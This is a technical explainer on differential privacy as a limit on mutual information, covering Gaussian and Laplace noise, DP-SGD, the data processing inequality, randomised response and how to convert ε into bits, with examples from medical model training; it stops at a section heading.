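# Differential privacy as a limit on mutual information: Gaussian channels, the noise in DP-SGD and the data processing inequality

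## Mutual information, noisy channels and differential privacy

A computation on personal data is differentially private when adding, removing or changing one person's data barely alters the probability of any result. A number written ε (epsilon) limits how large that change can be. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the tables of the 2020 census, its most prominent deployment according to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025). Engineers also use it to train machine-learning models on data they could not publish.

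Suppose a hospital trains a model to read chest radiographs and documents that ε is 2. How much can someone with access to the model learn about one patient whose images were used in training? In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on each of seven clinical datasets and ran membership inference attacks against them. These attacks use a model's predictions to try to work out whether a given patient's data were in the training set. Membership alone can reveal a diagnosis, for example if everyone in the training set had cancer. Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they succeeded almost every time.

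Training with differential privacy lowered the attacks' success, and smaller values of ε lowered it further. However, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that models can stay clinically acceptable at ε around 10 but often lose a lot of accuracy at ε around 1. Practitioners will therefore meet values anywhere in that range, and ε alone is hard to interpret. Information theory uses a more familiar unit, the bit.

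### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when logarithms are to base 2, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A yes/no diagnosis that applies to one patient in a hundred has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, because "no" is nearly always the right guess. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, interpret entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions an attacker needs to find the secret with the best strategy, though strictly that average can be up to one question higher than the entropy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat is 1.443 bits and one bit is 0.693 nats. The privacy literature uses nats because its definitions use powers of e, and ε is also on the nat scale.

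The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes. It averages the logarithm of their ratio over outcomes drawn from P:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4, then the divergence D(P‖Q) is ½ ln(0.5/0.75) + ½ ln(0.5/0.25), or 0.144 nats. This is the average evidence for P over Q that each toss of the fair coin provides. Swapping the coins gives 0.131 nats, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are the same, and it is infinite if P can produce an outcome that Q cannot.

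Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from seeing Y:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y),$$

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Let X be a diagnosis that is as likely as not, and Y the result of a test that is right nine times in ten whatever the truth. Before the test the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 bet, so the test result carries 0.531 bits about the diagnosis.

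Mutual information is also the average KL divergence between the distribution of Y given each value of X and the overall distribution of Y. The entropy formula can break down for continuous variables, such as trained weights with continuous noise in them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the extreme case, in which the mutual information of a continuous variable with itself is infinite. The divergence form avoids this problem, so it is the one to use for a model.

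Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the same reduction for an observer who already knows Z. The difference can be total. Suppose two patients each have a yes/no attribute, independent and equally likely either way, and a hospital publishes whether the two agree. To a stranger this is worth 0 bits about the first patient. To someone who knows the second patient's attribute it is worth 1 bit, the whole secret. (It can go the other way too. If Z already settles X, there is nothing left to learn and the conditional figure is zero.) A chain rule ties the conditional and unconditional quantities together:

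$$I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y).$$

What Y and Z jointly carry about X is what Y carries, plus what Z adds for someone who has seen Y.

### Channels and the data processing inequality

A channel is a rule that gives, for each input, a probability distribution over outputs. The diagnostic test above is a binary symmetric channel, which takes in one bit and flips it with a fixed probability f. The average information the output gives about the input depends on how likely each input is. If the diagnosis applies to one patient in a hundred, the test yields 0.025 bits on average, compared with 0.531 bits if it applies to half of patients.

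The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between input and output over all input distributions, so it doesn't depend on any particular one. For the binary symmetric channel, the mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y|X). H(Y|X) is the entropy of the flip, h(f), whatever the input distribution. H(Y) is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the two inputs are equally likely. The capacity is therefore 1 − h(f) bits.

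Capacity is the safer figure to quote for privacy, because it doesn't require guessing how common a condition is or what an attacker believed beforehand. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) argues, in contrast to earlier work, that a mutual information meant to match differential privacy has to take the worst case over data distributions, because differential privacy is a property of the algorithm and assumes nothing about how the data arose.

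Whoever receives a channel's output can do things with it: average it, feed it to another program, query it for years. The data processing inequality limits what all of that can achieve. If Z comes from Y, possibly with fresh randomness but without new access to X, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

The proof takes the chain rule and expands I(X;Y,Z) in both orders:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z).$$

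Since Z depends on X only through Y, someone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0. Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Y|Z) ≥ 0. The chain rule for mutual information then gives I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z). The same argument holds when every term is also conditioned on a variable W, as long as Z depends on X only through Y and W.

Suppose a clerk copies the test results and gets one in ten wrong. The combined flip probability is then 0.18, and the information falls from 0.531 bits to 0.320 bits, a loss that no later processing of the copies can recover.

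The condition about new access matters, and it is easy to miss when it fails. Cuff and Yu describe a system that first publishes a record encrypted with a random key of the same length, then publishes the key. Each release alone contains no information about the record, but the two together reveal it completely. Decryption does more than process the first release, because it also uses the key.

### What differential privacy requires

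Let M be a randomised algorithm, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by about 10 per cent, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.72. The looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. An algorithm that publishes one of n records at random satisfies this definition with δ = 1/n, even at ε = 0, but it exposes somebody's record every time it runs. Researchers therefore usually report ε at a δ far below 1/n.

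The meaning of a stated ε depends on how "differ in one record" is defined. Some definitions let neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, others by replacing one record with another. Alvim and colleagues prove that a guarantee of ε under add-or-remove gives a guarantee of 2ε under replacement, since a replacement is a removal followed by an addition.

The other choice is what counts as a record, and in medicine it matters more. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), a study of chest radiographs, one record is one radiograph, so the guarantee covers an image and not the patient, who may have contributed several. A guarantee for one record does extend to a group of k records, but ε grows k-fold and δ grows far faster. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) works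 this out for a model with ε = 1.99 per image and up to 124 images per patient. The patient-level ε is about 247 and δ is of the order of 10¹⁰³, but a δ above 1 constrains nothing. Among the models that Knolle and colleagues trained at ε = 1 per record, attacks on some patients did better than a one-record guarantee permits. This does not contradict the guarantee, because those patients had several records in the data.

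To meet the definition, an algorithm needs noise in proportion to its sensitivity, the most that one record can change the quantity it computes. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues that introduced the definition, uses a count as its first example. One person changes a count by at most 1, so it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. Shifting this density by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

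The average of unbounded numbers has no finite sensitivity, because one extreme value can change it by any amount. Sarwate and colleagues use this case to show that no amount of noise can make such an average both private and useful. The inputs must be bounded first, which is why DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the standard private training method, clips each record's gradient before adding noise.

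The definition also has an equivalent reading in terms of an attacker's errors. The attacker sees the output and must decide whether it came from D, which contains the patient's record, or from D′, which lacks it. Any decision rule comes down to a set S of outputs on which the attacker declares "present". The false alarm rate is then the probability of S under D′, and the missed detection rate is 1 minus the probability of S under D. Substituting these into the definition, in both directions, gives

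$$e^{\varepsilon}P_{FA} + P_{MD} \ge 1-\delta, \qquad P_{FA} + e^{\varepsilon}P_{MD} \ge 1-\delta.$$

With ε = 1 and negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a false alarm rate of 1 per cent can detect at most 2.7 per cent of true members. With ε = 2 the limit is 7.4 per cent. With ε = 10 the inequalities barely constrain the attacker, allowing them to miss fewer than one member in 20,000 at the same false alarm rate. If presence and absence are equally likely beforehand, adding the two inequalities (with δ = 0) shows that the attacker is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.731 at ε = 1.

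The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probabilities under D and D′, and it is the attacker's best evidence. Pure ε-differential privacy caps its absolute value at ε for every output. When the mechanism runs on D, the average privacy loss is the KL divergence between the two output distributions. A variant, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), uses a single parameter to limit both this average and the probability of large losses.

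### Randomised response at ε = 1

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask embarrassing questions in surveys, and *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) uses it as an introductory example of a differentially private mechanism. In one common version, the respondent tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. The answer is true three times in four, and a "yes" does not incriminate the respondent because it may have come from the coin.

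A true answer here has probability 0.75 and a false one 0.25, a ratio of 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. For ε = 1, the respondent should tell the truth with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731 and lie with probability 0.269. The value 0.731 is also the highest accuracy that ε = 1 allows an attacker who starts at even odds, so randomised response reaches the limit.

It is also a binary symmetric channel, and *Constructing Privacy Channels from Information Channels* (2019) treats it as one. The channel flips the secret bit with probability 0.269. The entropy of that flip is 0.840 bits, so the capacity is 1 − 0.840 = 0.160 bits, or 0.111 nats. Someone who reads a single answer therefore gains at most 0.16 bits, on average, about a secret that contains up to 1 bit. A "yes" raises the probability that the true answer is yes from 50 to 73 per cent, or from 1 to 2.7 per cent, depending on what the reader believed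 beforehand.

The analyst can still estimate the true share of people with the attribute. Each answer is "yes" with probability 0.269 plus 0.462 times that share, so the analyst can solve for the share from the observed fraction of "yes" answers. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.1 percentage points.

The KL divergence between the answer distributions of a "yes" person and a "no" person is 0.462 nats, about four times the capacity. The divergence is larger because it compares the two distributions with each other, while mutual information compares each with their average, and halving a small gap cuts the divergence to about a quarter. For small ε, the divergence is close to ε²/2 and the mutual information close to ε²/8, both in nats. *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) derives the second formula and notes that the ratio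 comes out as 2.77 instead of 4 if the divergence is in nats and the mutual information in bits.

| ε | Probability of a true answer | Capacity (bits) | ε²/8, converted to bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.473 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.942 | 4.51 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.999 | 18.0 |

The small-ε formula is accurate to within about 13 per cent at ε = 1 but useless by ε = 5, where it gives more than four bits for a secret that holds one. The capacity column is more worrying for medical models, because it shows that a mechanism can reveal a yes/no secret almost completely and still satisfy ε = 10. A model trained at ε = 10 does not necessarily leak that much, since ε is an upper limit that randomised response reaches and a long training run with Gaussian noise may stay well below. Randomised response is still a fair example, because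 *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) proves that, once ε is large enough, no other ε-private way for people to randomise their own data carries more mutual information.

### History

Researchers in genome privacy used mutual information as a privacy measure before differential privacy existed, according to Ünsal and Önen's survey, *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022). In 2006 Dwork and colleagues instead bounded a worst-case ratio of probabilities with a parameter ε, which they sometimes called "the leakage". In 2010 Alvim and colleagues treated a private query system as a channel from the true answer to the reported one. They proved that differential privacy bounds the mutual information, but that a bound on mutual information does not guarantee differential privacy. Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even if a mechanism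 occasionally reveals a record completely. For example, a mechanism that publishes a yes/no record one time in a thousand, and otherwise prints nothing, has a capacity of 0.001 bits but satisfies ε-differential privacy for no finite ε. Most of this early work measured information about the whole database. In 2016 Cuff and Yu measured information about one record, given all the others, and showed that limiting it gives a guarantee weaker than ε-differential privacy and stronger than the (ε, δ) version. The US standards institute NIST finalised its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. Later that year Sarwate and colleagues still described the choice of privacy parameters as arguably the most important challenge for practitioners, and pointed to recent work that replaces ε with the success rate of an attack.

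## Choosing the secret and the observer

Mutual information between the training data and the model is defined only when both have a probability distribution. A fixed list of training records leaves no uncertainty to reduce, so its mutual information with the model is zero. Anyone stating a limit in bits therefore has to specify which datasets were possible and how likely each was, which part of the data is the secret, what the observer knew beforehand and what the observer sees.

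Let X₁ to Xₙ be the records, X₋ᵢ all of them except record i, and Y everything the trainer releases. There are three candidates:

- The per-record leakage, I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ), is what Y reveals about one record to someone who knows all the others.
- The unconditional information, I(Xᵢ; Y), is what Y reveals about one record to a stranger, who knows only the distribution of the data.
- The whole-dataset information, I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y), is what Y reveals about all the records together.

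Suppose a hospital counts how many of its 10,000 patients have some yes/no attribute and publishes the count plus Laplace noise of scale 10, which satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1. The table compares a population in which each patient's attribute is an independent fair coin toss with one in which a single toss decides it for everyone, as if the attribute were exposure to the town's only water supply.

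| | Independent patients | Identical patients |
|---|---|---|
| Per-record leakage | 0.0017 bits | 0 bits |
| Unconditional information | 0.00007 bits | 1 bit |
| Whole-dataset information | 2.0 bits | 1 bit |

If patients are independent, the largest figure is almost 30,000 times the smallest for the same release. The true count typically differs from its average by about 50, and the noise by about 14, so the output distinguishes roughly four levels of the count, or about 2 bits. To a stranger, the other 9,999 patients' attributes act as extra noise that masks any one patient's, so the unconditional information is much smaller than the per-record leakage.

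An output must carry some information about the whole dataset to be useful, so the whole-dataset information is the wrong quantity to keep tiny. The hospital's count must carry its 2 bits to be accurate to within about 14 patients, and a model that has learned anything from its data must carry information about them too. Cuff and Yu observe that the information version of "free-lunch privacy", a definition that requires any two datasets to give similar outputs, limits everything the output can convey. Some facts about a whole dataset are sensitive in themselves and need separate treatment, but otherwise the choice is between the two quantities that concern a single record.

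### Mutual-information differential privacy

Cuff and Yu take the per-record leakage and require it to stay small in the worst case. An algorithm satisfies κ-mutual-information differential privacy if

$$\sup_{i,\,P} I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i}) \le \kappa \text{ nats}.$$

The supremum is the least upper bound over every record i and every distribution P of the whole dataset. Cuff and Yu write ε for the limit, but this ε is not the one in ordinary differential privacy.

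Conditioning on X₋ᵢ describes an attacker who knows every record but one and wants to learn the last. Cuff and Yu call this the strong adversary. Ünsal and Önen trace another name, the informed adversary, to the 2006 paper by Dwork and colleagues. Ordinary differential privacy implicitly covers the same attacker, because it compares two neighbouring datasets with all the other records held fixed.

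The supremum over P removes any assumption about the data, just as taking the capacity does for a single channel. Ünsal and Önen describe a variant without the maximisation, whose values hold only for the assumed data distribution.

Do and Alabi (2026), in *Diffusion Sensitivity Geometry and Strong Duality for Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs*, restate the definition as a capacity, which makes the supremum over all distributions of 10,000 records much simpler. When all records except record i are fixed at some values u, the algorithm is a channel whose input is the value of record i and whose output is Y. The supremum equals the largest capacity of these channels over all i and u.

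For any P, the per-record leakage is an average, over the possible values u of the other records, of the information that passes through the channel for u. Each term is at most the capacity of its channel, so the average is at most the largest capacity. Conversely, suppose that under P the other records always equal one fixed u, and record i has the distribution that achieves the capacity of the channel for u. The leakage then equals that capacity. Since u can be any value, the supremum over P is at least the largest capacity.

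For the hospital's count, every u gives the same channel, which adds a known number and Laplace noise to a 0 or a 1. Its capacity is 0.0017 bits, reached when 0 and 1 are equally likely.

### When records resemble each other

The supremum covers distributions in which the records depend on each other, but it gives no protection against such dependence. This follows from the capacity argument, because the per-record leakage reaches its maximum when the other records are constants, which cannot be correlated with any record.

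The column for identical patients follows an example from Cuff and Yu, in which all n entries equal a single fair coin toss and a curator publishes their average with Laplace noise. Someone who knows 9,999 of the patients already knows the last one, so the count adds nothing and the per-record leakage is 0. A stranger sees a number close to 0 or close to 10,000. Noise of scale 10 is too small to hide that difference, so the stranger learns every patient's attribute, which is one bit about each.

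Dependence between records can do similar damage even when they are not identical. Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, repeat an older example in which a patient called Bob has an attribute j, and the number of cancer patients in the database is 10,000 times j. A count released with ε = 0.1 then reveals j when divided by 10,000 and rounded. They also prove a general result for a record that is 0 with small probability α and that all the other records copy with some further probability. A noisy average at or below zero then makes it nearly certain that the record is 0. This multiplies the probability of that value by almost 1/α, as much as publishing the record would. The result holds for large n even if the probability of copying shrinks in proportion to 1/n. However, their measure depends on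 the single most revealing output. Such outputs become rare as copying does, so the mutual information, which averages over outputs, falls towards zero in that case.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) argue in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that many authors have misread differential privacy as a limit on association when it limits causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Changing the answer Ada submits shifts the output probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely she and Byron are related. Changing Ada's genes could also change Byron's answer, so the factor could be as large as e^(2ε). Differential privacy protects secrets *from* Ada, such as her answer, but does not give the same protection to secrets *about* her, which other people's data may also contain.

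The per-record leakage seems to be the right quantity for a patient deciding whether to join the hospital's count, because if the patients were identical, the count would expose that patient whether or not they joined. The unconditional information measures what a reader of the count can infer about that patient.

If the records are independent, one limit covers both questions. The chain rule gives

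$$I(X_i;Y,X_{-i}) = I(X_i;X_{-i}) + I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i}).$$

With independent records the first term on the right is zero, so the left side equals the per-record leakage. The left side is also at least I(Xᵢ; Y), because seeing X₋ᵢ as well as Y cannot reduce what an observer learns. Hence

$$I(X_i;Y) \le I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i}).$$

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) extends this to reconstruction attempts. Any guess that an attacker computes from the released weights and all the other records contains no more information about the target than the per-record leakage.

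Without independence, the same two steps still give something useful:

$$I(X_i;Y) \le I(X_i;X_{-i}) + I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i}).$$

A stranger learns at most the per-record leakage plus whatever the other records already reveal about this one. With identical patients, this bound is 0 + 1 bits, which is exactly what the stranger learns. The second term depends on the data and is unaffected by the algorithm's noise, but preprocessing can increase it. Bourne and Allison warn that computing a preprocessing step across the training set and then applying it to the same set breaks independence between records. Subtracting the average image from every radiograph would be one example.

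Another response is to limit the unconditional information directly. In *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) maximise I(Xᵢ; Y) over every belief an attacker might hold about the dataset that has at least b bits of entropy, an assumption they consider more realistic than independence. This helps only when b is very high. Suppose 500 of the hospital's patients share one coin toss and the other 9,500 are independent. The entropy is 9,501 bits out of a possible 10,000, but the shared toss moves the count by 500, about ten times its typical variation, so the count still reveals a full bit about each of the 500. For a training run, the per-record leakage is easier to defend because it can be limited from the algorithm alone. The dependence between records then needs separate treatment.

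### The unit and the fact to protect

Xᵢ stands for one unit of privacy, which can be one training example, one sequence of text or everything one user contributed.

The secret is awkward to choose for text because trainers usually cut and pack documents into sequences of a fixed length. Unless they decide otherwise, the protected unit is one such sequence, and a long email thread may be spread over dozens of them. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) notes that protecting a single item of sequential data can still reveal patterns across a document, conversation or trajectory, and treats protecting the whole user as the natural goal.

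Cuff and Yu show that the information revealed about a user with k sequences can exceed k times the limit for one sequence. In a version of their example, two records each hold a 20-bit number. With probability 0.99, the algorithm prints nothing informative. Otherwise it prints the number if both records hold the same one, and the word "different" if they do not. Someone who knows the second record learns a yes/no fact about the first with probability 0.01, which is at most 0.01 bits on average. But if one user supplied both records, with the same number in each, a stranger learns all 20 bits with probability 0.01. That is 0.2 bits on average, which is 20 times the per-record limit, although the user has only two records.

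So the trainer has to recompute the limit with the user as the record, which in DP-SGD means clipping each user's combined gradient. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists capping each user's contribution as a step in preparing data. Protecting larger units reduces accuracy. According to *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025), treating a correlated group of people as a single entry is effective, but the noise becomes unmanageable as the group grows. Even user-level protection does not cover a home address that also appears in three relatives' messages.

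The secret may be the record's content or merely its presence in the training set. Presence is a yes/no fact that contains at most 1 bit, while an image may contain thousands. Bourne and Allison focus on content, for cases where everyone knows who took part but not what their data show. Cuff and Yu's definition also covers presence if "absent" is one of the values a record can take.

### What the observer sees

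Bourne and Allison's attacker knows the model's architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, every other record, the size of the training set and the distribution of the records. The attacker also sees the weights after every training step. Proofs about DP-SGD often assume even more knowledge. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes an adversary who also learns, at every step, the batch size and the sum of the clipped gradients of all records except the target. Subtracting that sum from the noisy update leaves only noise if the target is absent from the step, and noise plus the target's gradient if it is present. The paper notes that nobody realistically has this knowledge, but assuming it simplifies the analysis. Extra knowledge of this kind can only raise the information that the attacker obtains, so a limit that holds for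 the stronger attacker also holds for the weaker one.

What the trainer releases varies more in practice. Some publish checkpoints from throughout the run, some publish only the final weights, and some keep the weights and sell answers. The final weights are part of the full history, and the answers are computed from the final weights. By the data processing inequality, the final weights therefore reveal no more about the secret than the full history does, and the answers reveal no more than the final weights. A limit for the full history is also valid for a chatbot's answers, though it may be far too pessimistic. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) calls this a mismatch, because DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, while a deployed language model exposes only its outputs. It is harder to determine how much less an observer learns when the training steps stay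 hidden.

The data processing inequality covers only what the trainer computes from the private weights. The trainer uses the data again when measuring a loss curve on the raw training records or choosing settings by comparing runs without noise. If the trainer publishes either the curve or the settings, that result belongs in Y and needs its own noise.

### A checklist for leakage statements

The Pufferfish framework, a generalisation of differential privacy, makes this kind of naming part of the definition. As *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) sets it out, a user of the framework must list the secrets, the pairs of secrets that an attacker should not be able to tell apart, and the data distributions considered plausible. A statement in bits needs similar care. For the hospital it could read: "The published count reveals at most 0.0017 bits about any one patient's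 attribute, whatever the distribution of the data, to someone who knows the other 9,999 patients' attributes and sees nothing else computed from them." A statement about a trained model should name:

- the unit, meaning one example, one sequence or all of one user's data, with any cap on how much a user contributes;
- the fact about that unit that is secret, its content or its presence, and roughly how many bits it holds;
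- what the observer knows beforehand, in particular whether that includes all the other records;
- the distribution of the data, either every possible one (which makes the figure a capacity) or a particular one, described well enough to check;
- any assumption that the records are independent, if the statement is also meant for observers who do not know the other records;
- what the observer sees, whether every training step, the final weights or only outputs, along with anything else that the trainer computed from the data and released;
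- whether the figure is in bits or nats, and whether it is a proven upper limit or an estimate.

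## Converting a privacy guarantee into bits

Trainers rarely publish a limit in bits. They usually publish ε, ε together with δ, or the parameter of a related definition. Most of these guarantees limit the KL divergence between the output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets, which in turn limits the leakage per record. The pair (ε, δ), which trainers publish most often, does not convert this way.

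### From neighbouring outputs to per-record leakage

The second step is the same for every definition. Fix the values u of all records except record i. For each value x that record i might take, let Pₓ be the resulting distribution of the output Y. An observer who knows u but not x expects Y to follow the average of these distributions, P̄, weighted by how likely each x is. Mutual information is the average divergence from that overall distribution:

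$$I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i}=u) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D(P_x\|\bar P).$$

KL divergence is convex in its second argument, which means that the divergence from an average of distributions is at most the average of the divergences from each of them. Hence

$$D(P_x\|\bar P) \le \mathbb{E}_{x'}\, D(P_x\|P_{x'}).$$

Every term on the right compares two datasets that differ only in record i. If the output distributions of any two neighbouring datasets are at most κ nats apart, each term is at most κ, and so is the average over x and u. The proof does not depend on how the data are distributed, so the limit holds for every data distribution.

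Cuff and Yu give this proof and also describe it geometrically. The capacity of a channel is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the Pₓ, and the radius cannot exceed the largest distance between two points in the ball. The radius can be much smaller than that distance, as it is for randomised response.

Cuff and Yu's neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record, whereas many guarantees for trained models cover adding or removing one. A small change to the argument deals with this. For any reference distribution Q,

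$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D(P_x\|Q) = I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i}=u) + D(\bar P\|Q).$$

The last term is never negative, so the leakage is at most the average divergence from Q, for any Q. Let Q be the output distribution when record i is absent. Each Pₓ then differs from Q by the removal of one record, so an add-or-remove guarantee of κ nats limits what the output reveals about the record's content to κ nats. Converting to a replacement guarantee first would give a looser bound, because it doubles ε and quadruples ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, by the group-privacy result in Bun and Steinke's *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016).

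### Pure differential privacy

Let P and Q be the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, and let Z be the ratio P(y)/Q(y) at an output y drawn from Q. Pure ε-differential privacy keeps Z between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The average of Z is 1, because the probabilities in P sum to 1. The divergence D(P‖Q) is the average of Z ln Z.

The function Z ln Z curves upwards, so spreading Z towards the ends of its range while holding its average at 1 can only raise the divergence. The largest value therefore comes from a Z that takes only the two extreme values. For the average to be 1, Z must equal e^ε with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) and e^(−ε) otherwise. Substituting these gives

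$$D(P\|Q) \le \frac{\varepsilon e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} = \varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} = \varepsilon\tanh(\varepsilon/2)\ \text{nats}.$$

Cuff and Yu prove this bound in a less compact form and note that a pair of two-outcome distributions attains it. Randomised response produces such a pair, so the bound on the divergence is tight. For small ε the bound is close to ε²/2, the simpler bound that Bun and Steinke prove, and for large ε it approaches ε nats.

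As a bound on the leakage it is loose, because it measures the distance between two points and the leakage depends on the radius. Applying the same argument to the radius gives the exact answer. For one output y, let r be the ratio Pₓ(y)/P̄(y). Its average over x is 1, and under a replacement guarantee its largest and smallest values differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The leakage is the average of r ln r. Again the worst case has r only at the two ends of its range, but now the range can slide up or down as long as it contains 1. Maximising over its position gives

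$$I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i}) \le K - 1 - \ln K, \qquad K = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

For small ε, this limit is about ε²/8, a quarter of the divergence bound. The leakage can reach it if the record has enough possible values. For example, suppose the record is a position on a circle, and the algorithm publishes a random position whose probability density is e^ε times as high inside an arc around the true position as outside it. With the right arc length, the leakage equals the limit.

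| ε | Divergence bound, ε·tanh(ε/2) (nats) | Divergence bound (bits) | Largest leakage for any record (bits) | Largest leakage for a yes/no record (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0072 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.667 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| 8 | 7.99 | 11.5 | 7.10 | 0.996 |

The hospital's count, with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, leaked 0.0017 bits per patient, which is close to the most that ε = 0.1 permits. At ε = 8 the guarantee provides very little privacy for a yes/no fact, and for a richer record it permits a leak of about 7 bits, enough to narrow 137 equally likely values down to one. The two right-hand columns assume a replacement guarantee. The divergence bound holds for either kind of neighbour, so it is safer to quote when a trainer has not said which kind applies.

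### zCDP and Gaussian differential privacy

Gaussian noise satisfies pure ε-differential privacy for no finite ε, because the privacy loss grows without limit for outputs far out in the tail. Such outputs are rare, so a useful definition has to limit large losses according to how often they occur. Zero-concentrated differential privacy does this with the Rényi divergence of order α, defined for α > 1 as

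$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

A larger α puts more weight on the outputs with the largest losses. As α falls to 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence, which is the average loss. As α grows without limit, it approaches the largest loss, which pure differential privacy caps at ε.

An algorithm M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and all α > 1,

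$$D_\alpha(M(D)\|M(D')) \le \rho\alpha.$$

Bun and Steinke show that the Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises. The KL divergence is therefore at most ρα for every α above 1, and letting α approach 1 gives a bound of ρ. The per-record leakage is thus at most ρ nats, or 1.443ρ bits.

Bun and Steinke modelled their definition of zCDP on Gaussian noise. If one record can change a number by at most Δ and the algorithm adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the Rényi divergence of order α between its outputs on neighbouring datasets is at most αΔ²/(2σ²). Two neighbouring datasets whose true answers differ by Δ have exactly this divergence at every α. The algorithm therefore satisfies zCDP with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). If the hospital added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to its count, ρ would be 0.005 and the limit would be 0.0072 bits, the same as the divergence bound for Laplace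 noise at ε = 0.1.

Gaussian differential privacy describes the same kind of protection in terms of an attacker's errors. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if its outputs on any two neighbouring datasets are at least as hard to tell apart as single draws from two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and μ. This means that, at every false alarm rate, the best attacker misses true members at least as often as the best test between the two normal distributions misses draws from the one with mean μ.

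The proof uses a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell to get from errors to information. If one pair of distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every false alarm rate, then a single randomised procedure, applied the same way whichever distribution the sample came from, turns the easier pair into the harder one. Processing cannot increase KL divergence, so the divergence between the algorithm's output distributions is at most the divergence between the two normal distributions. This is μ²/2 nats by the Gaussian formula with Δ = μ and σ = 1, so μ = 1 gives a limit of 0.72 bits.

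The same argument works at every α, so μ-Gaussian differential privacy implies zCDP with ρ = μ²/2. The reverse does not hold. Randomised response at ε = 1 satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.5, which corresponds to μ = 1, but it does not satisfy 1-Gaussian differential privacy, because an attacker starting at even odds is right 73 per cent of the time against it and 69 per cent of the time against the two normal distributions.

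### Why ε and δ are not enough

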